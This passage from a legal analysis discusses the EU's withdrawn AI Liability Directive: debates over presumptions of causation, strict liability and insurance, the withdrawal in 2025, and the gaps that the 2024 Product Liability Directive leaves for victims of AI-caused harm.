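She could also have argued that the output was the freeze rather than the match. A human check would have come before the freeze and could have prevented it. This argument would have depended on the court regarding the automatic freeze as part of the AI system.

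### The car that leaves the road

Bertolini's main example raises the same problem of where an AI system ends. A car has a self-driving function that the driver can switch off. The car leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A part may have failed, the driver may have been steering, or the driver may have ignored a warning to take over.

If the whole car counts as the AI system, its movement is the output and clearly caused the damage. The claimant would still have had to prove a breach of duty and meet the likelihood condition, so Bertolini went too far when he thought that this reading would come close to strict liability for every accident while the technology is in use.

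If only the self-driving function counts, the claimant must first show that this function, rather than the driver, steered the car off the road. Bertolini called this circular because the claimant must work out what caused the accident before getting help with proving causation. He concluded that splitting causation into two links was artificial, and that it was wrong to assume the link between output and damage is the easier one to prove.

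Hacker, by contrast, expected the link between an AI system's output and the damage to be the easiest of the three conditions to meet, because showing that such output caused damage is generally no harder than showing that any other machine did.

Hacker is right about Ms Smith's case. She can prove what the freeze did to her without knowing anything about the software. The presumption would have helped her with the other link, which she cannot see, so the rule is not circular. Bertolini's objection is stronger when a person and a machine share control, which he expects to become more common. But even then, the difficulty is not always specific to AI. After an accident in an older car with cruise control, a court may also have to find out whether the driver or the machine was controlling the speed. The Commission only wanted to give victims of AI the same protection as other victims.

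A log could often show who was steering. But the disclosure rule in Article 3 covered only high-risk systems, and as Hacker noted, the draft AI Act did not classify self-driving cars as high-risk. The owner of the parked vehicle might therefore have had to prove who was steering without a right to disclosure of the log.

Czechia asked the Council why a claimant should have to prove the link between output and damage to benefit from a presumption about a different link. In most cases, this condition would have added little to her burden, because she would have had to prove that link to win anyway.

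### Medical negligence

Bertolini also saw a conflict with medical negligence law. He gave the example of a doctor in private practice who uses an AI system for diagnosis. Courts normally examine what this particular doctor could have been expected to do in the circumstances. Bertolini feared that Article 4(3) would reduce this to whether the doctor had followed the system's instructions, so that doctors who use AI would face a different standard from those who do not. Courts could have avoided this by attributing the harm to the doctor rather than the system, but then the directive would rarely have applied.

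Recital 15 would have excluded most cases of this kind, because diagnostic software usually only advises the doctor. The conflict could still have arisen with a system that acts on the patient directly. Suppose a doctor ignores an instruction to enter the patient's current weight, and an automatic pump then gives an overdose. Under Article 4(3), the court could have presumed that ignoring the instruction led to the overdose. In Hacker's view, member states could have continued to require negligence in addition to a breach of duty, so the court would still have decided under national law whether the doctor had been negligent.

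But Article 4(3) was ambiguous. It treated the fault condition as met once the claimant proved that the user had breached one of the listed duties, and it did not mention negligence. Czechia raised the same problem about providers, asking whether a claimant would have to prove fault or only non-compliance with the AI Act. A court that read the article literally could have reached the result that Bertolini feared.

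## The postponed question of strict liability and insurance, and the withdrawal

Under strict liability, Ms Smith would have had to prove only that the false match caused her losses, not that there was fault in SmartView's training data or the bank's supervision. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) postponed the decision on whether EU law should go this far until a later review.

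### The review under Article 5

The Commission would have had to report on how well the disclosure rule and the presumption of causality were working. It would also have had to assess whether operators of certain AI systems, meaning those who control their operation, should be liable without fault and whether they needed insurance, considering the effect on the uptake of AI, especially by small and medium-sized firms. It could have added a legislative proposal "where appropriate", but would not have been required to.

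Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and the Commission's report was due five years after that. If the directive had entered into force on 1 July 2025, states would have had until 1 July 2027 to comply. They would have sent their first data by 31 December 2029 and then every year, and the Commission would have reported by 1 July 2032. The Parliament and the Council would then have had to negotiate any law on strict liability, so victims could hardly have used it before the mid-2030s.

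Article 5 left the choice of data to a monitoring programme. In its memorandum, the Commission suggested using reports on how the new rules worked in court and in settlements, along with incident reports under the AI Act. In the impact assessment, it added that it would examine how often AI systems injured bystanders and whether victims still went without compensation. Uncompensated victims would have been hard to count, because those who give up before suing leave no judgment or settlement.

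### The three options

The Commission compared three options in the impact assessment. The first was only to help claimants with proof, the second was to add strict liability at once, and the third, which it called the staged approach, was to help with proof and later review whether strict liability was needed.

Immediate strict liability would have applied only to professionals who operate highly autonomous systems that can cause frequent or severe harm to the public. An annex would have listed the systems. The Commission thought autonomous vehicles and drones might qualify, but not a stationary robot in a closed area. If insurance were compulsory, the victim could have claimed directly from the operator's insurer. The insurer could then have recovered the money from, say, the manufacturer of a defective robot.

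| Option | Estimated rise in liability insurance premiums in the EU, per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help with proof only | EUR 5.35–16.1 million | 24 |
| Help with proof and immediate strict liability | EUR 8.89–26.82 million, or EUR 12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance | 21 |
| Staged approach | EUR 5.35–16.1 million at first | 24 |

Immediate strict liability lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence with other law and proportionality, but none on efficiency. Even the highest estimate of extra premiums is less than 0.1% of the more than EUR 42 billion that EU policyholders pay for liability insurance each year.

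The Commission wrote in its memorandum that the staged approach ranked highest, but in its own scores that approach tied with the option that offered only help with proof. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, had objected that the two options seemed identical in substance, since the Commission could review either law later, and that unequal scores would lack credibility. The Commission then scored them equally and chose the staged approach on political grounds, because it at least acknowledged the Parliament's request for strict liability and the public support for it.

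The Board also found that the economic study behind the assessment had not modelled these options. Deloitte had examined packages that combined help with proof and strict liability, but not help with proof alone. The Commission replied that most of the benefit would come from legal certainty, which help with proof would also provide. That is possible, but the forecast gain of at least EUR 500 million still relied on a study of a more ambitious law than the one the Commission proposed.

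### The case for and against strict liability

On 20 October 2020, the Parliament had asked for strict liability in a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German conservative. It wanted operators of high-risk AI to be liable even when not at fault, and to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

The Commission's public consultation of 2021–22 drew 233 responses to its questions on AI. Of the 88 EU citizens who answered the question on strict liability, 68 supported uniform rules for certain AI systems. Four of the seven consumer organisations supported minimum rules that would let member states go further, and none supported uniform ones. Among businesses, 59 of 84 opposed minimum rules but only 35 opposed uniform ones, probably because uniform rules would have avoided differences between countries. Almost all of the nine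 small and medium-sized companies that took part approved of strict liability.

These numbers are small, and the respondents chose to take part, so they do not show what Europeans or their companies think in general. The Commission also did not ask about the staged approach, which it developed afterwards.

Business associations argued that AI is not generally more dangerous than other technologies and that existing national strict liability rules were sufficient. Some thought new rules would be premature and would deter innovation. Insurers pointed out that they had little data on AI accidents and might have to charge high premiums at first.

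The European Commission also noted that, in some countries, a company could have been strictly liable for harm caused by an AI system but liable only for fault if it did the same job without AI. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot might have had an easier claim than one hit by a bicycle courier. This conflicted with the Commission's aim of equal protection, although the robot's victim may never learn why it failed to stop.

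In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the European Commission postponed the decision on strict liability until it had more information about AI and its uses, mainly because the products most likely to need strict liability were not yet widely available. It could not define them precisely enough for a law, and it did not know whether helping claimants with proof would be enough.

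This was a reasonable argument in 2022, yet the Commission proposed its rules on proof without court cases to support them either. It also admitted that if these rules were insufficient, victims would bear the consequences until the review was complete.

### Two studies for the Parliament

The Parliament's legal affairs committee was not satisfied with this analysis and asked for a second one. In the study the Parliament published in September 2024, Hacker found that the Commission had considered too few options and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. He proposed a mix of strict and fault-based liability. He also suggested a regulation covering all software, which would have avoided disputes over whether a program counts as AI.

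Bertolini's study appeared on 24 July 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal. He compared four options and thought strict liability for high-risk AI would be best, followed by a new fault-based rule for the same systems. He rejected withdrawal but considered it less harmful than adopting the Commission's text unchanged.

Under Bertolini's version of strict liability, a victim would know whom to sue without finding out what went wrong. She would claim from the provider if she had been using its product or service, or from the deployer if another business had been using the system. The business held liable could recover the money from others in the supply chain, insure against the risk and pass on the cost through prices. Only force majeure, and perhaps extreme recklessness by the victim, would excuse the defendant. Bertolini opposed a cap on compensation,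 since a limit of EUR 2 million might be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car accident involving several people.

This would have worked well for Ms Smith. The bank would have paid her and could then have argued with SmartView about the training data. It is less clear how it would have worked for the accountant whose job application was rejected. Every rejected applicant loses something, but most rejections are lawful. A court would still have needed a test for identifying the unlawful ones, such as whether the rejection breached discrimination law, and the accountant would again have had to show how the system had treated her.

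Bertolini modelled his second choice on the Parliament's 2020 rules for AI that is not high-risk. The defendant would be liable unless it proved, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed all updates. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. This would have helped claimants more than Article 4 of the proposal, under which they usually had to prove a breach of duty themselves.

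Bertolini ranked the unchanged proposal last because he expected it to leave the differences between national laws in place and make a better EU law harder to pass. The second reason is weaker than the first, because Article 5 would have obliged the Commission to consider strict liability again, although only after many years. The withdrawal removed that obligation, and Bertolini himself expected it to keep AI liability off the EU's agenda for a long time.

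### How the proposal ended

The Parliament and the Council made slow progress. The Parliament's legal affairs committee, with Voss in charge of the file, waited for the AI Act to pass and resumed work after the Commission updated its text in July 2024. It held a hearing on 30 January 2025 and planned to vote a year later. In the Council, national governments had held only preliminary discussions, though Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

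On 11 February 2025, twelve days after the hearing, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. The reason it gave was "no foreseeable agreement", which was a prediction, since neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Critics suspected the Commission had given in to US pressure. Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, denied this in the Financial Times and said the EU wanted to cut bureaucracy and become more competitive. In April, as Bertolini noted, Virkkunen also said that the Commission had proposed many digital rules and needed to simplify them before presenting new ones.

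The timing does not prove that the US influenced the decision, because the Commission prepares its work programme well in advance and the directive had opponents in Europe too. But Virkkunen's explanations differ from the official one, because wanting fewer rules would have been a reason to withdraw the proposal even if the Parliament and the Council had been close to agreement.

Many members of the Parliament criticised the decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. Voss wanted to keep working on the file, and consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission for new liability rules. But on 20 May 2025, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and urged the legal affairs committee to recommend rejection.

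The committee's point about timing was reasonable, because neither the new Product Liability Directive nor the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied yet, and nobody could say how well they would work. But the new directive's text already made clear that it would not provide compensation for discrimination or purely financial loss.

The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. The Parliament and the Council could not continue without it, because they can generally pass EU laws only on a proposal from the Commission.

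### What the new Product Liability Directive provides

People harmed by AI must now rely on the 2024 Product Liability Directive and on national law without the help the proposal would have given them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

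The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It drops the EUR 500 threshold for property damage and covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the father in the stroller case might now have a claim against the robot's manufacturer. Its rules on evidence resemble those of the withdrawn proposal but differ in several ways.

| | AI liability proposal of 2022 | Product Liability Directive of 2024 |
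|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | People, businesses and public bodies | People only |
| Who can be liable | Anyone at fault, including users | Manufacturers and certain other businesses, such as importers |
| Damage | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to property or data not used for work |
| Disclosure | High-risk AI only, but also before a lawsuit and from third parties | Any product, but only between the parties to a lawsuit |
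| If the defendant withholds evidence | The court presumes a breach of duty | The court presumes a defect |
| Causal link the court can presume | From fault to output | From defect to damage |

Article 9 of the 2024 directive, like the proposal, requires a claimant to present a plausible case before the court orders disclosure. The defendant can also obtain evidence from the claimant. Courts can require either side to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which partly addresses the EDPS's concern that only experts could read the records.

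Under Article 10, the court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The stroller family might therefore succeed by showing that the robot drove into an object it should have avoided, without explaining why its vision software failed.

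Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. This goes further than Article 4 of the proposal, which did not cover the link between an AI system's output and the damage. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

Bertolini nevertheless expected the directive to play only a minor part in AI cases. Victims rarely used the 1985 version, and the new presumptions largely repeat what courts had already developed. The product must still be defective, and manufacturers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also does not cover damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss in an accident.

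The accountant gains nothing from the new directive, because discrimination alone does not count as damage and her employer is not a manufacturer. Ms Smith cannot use it against SmartView or the bank, because her losses are purely financial. The same is true of a business that loses money because of faulty AI. A patient cannot use it against a hospital that carelessly used an AI system that was not defective. All of them depend on national liability law or on more specific rules, such as those on discrimination. Ms Smith might also claim under the GDPR, which provides for compensation when a company handles personal data unlawfully.

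A further delay weakens the new rules on evidence. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a claimant cannot use a breach of these duties to establish a defect, and companies might not yet be keeping the records she would want to see. The delay would also have affected the withdrawn proposal, because its disclosure rule and its presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended on the same duties.

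### New calls for legislation in 2026

Some member states are making the kind of national rules that the Commission had wanted to pre-empt. Germany has had a law on automated driving since 2021. Italy's AI law of September 2025 requires the government to protect injured people in civil cases, including through rules on the burden of proof.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have revived the debate at EU level. ActuIA reported that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. The 2024 directive does not help these customers, because it covers injuries but not lost money. The withdrawn proposal might not have helped much either, since a customer's claim against a bank is usually based on their contract.

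Harm before a product is sold may be a better argument for new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) described how recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when an agent causes damage during testing. Under the 2024 directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service. The victim must then prove fault under national law. The presumption in Article 4 might have helped, because it was not limited to products on the market. In the same programme, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach.

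Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the Parliament was still divided over bringing the rules back. One Green member rejected the argument that liability holds back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for a defective AI product that injures someone, but the new Product Liability Directive already covers that case. Supporters of another law will have to argue from victims that directive leaves out, such as Ms Smith and the accountant.
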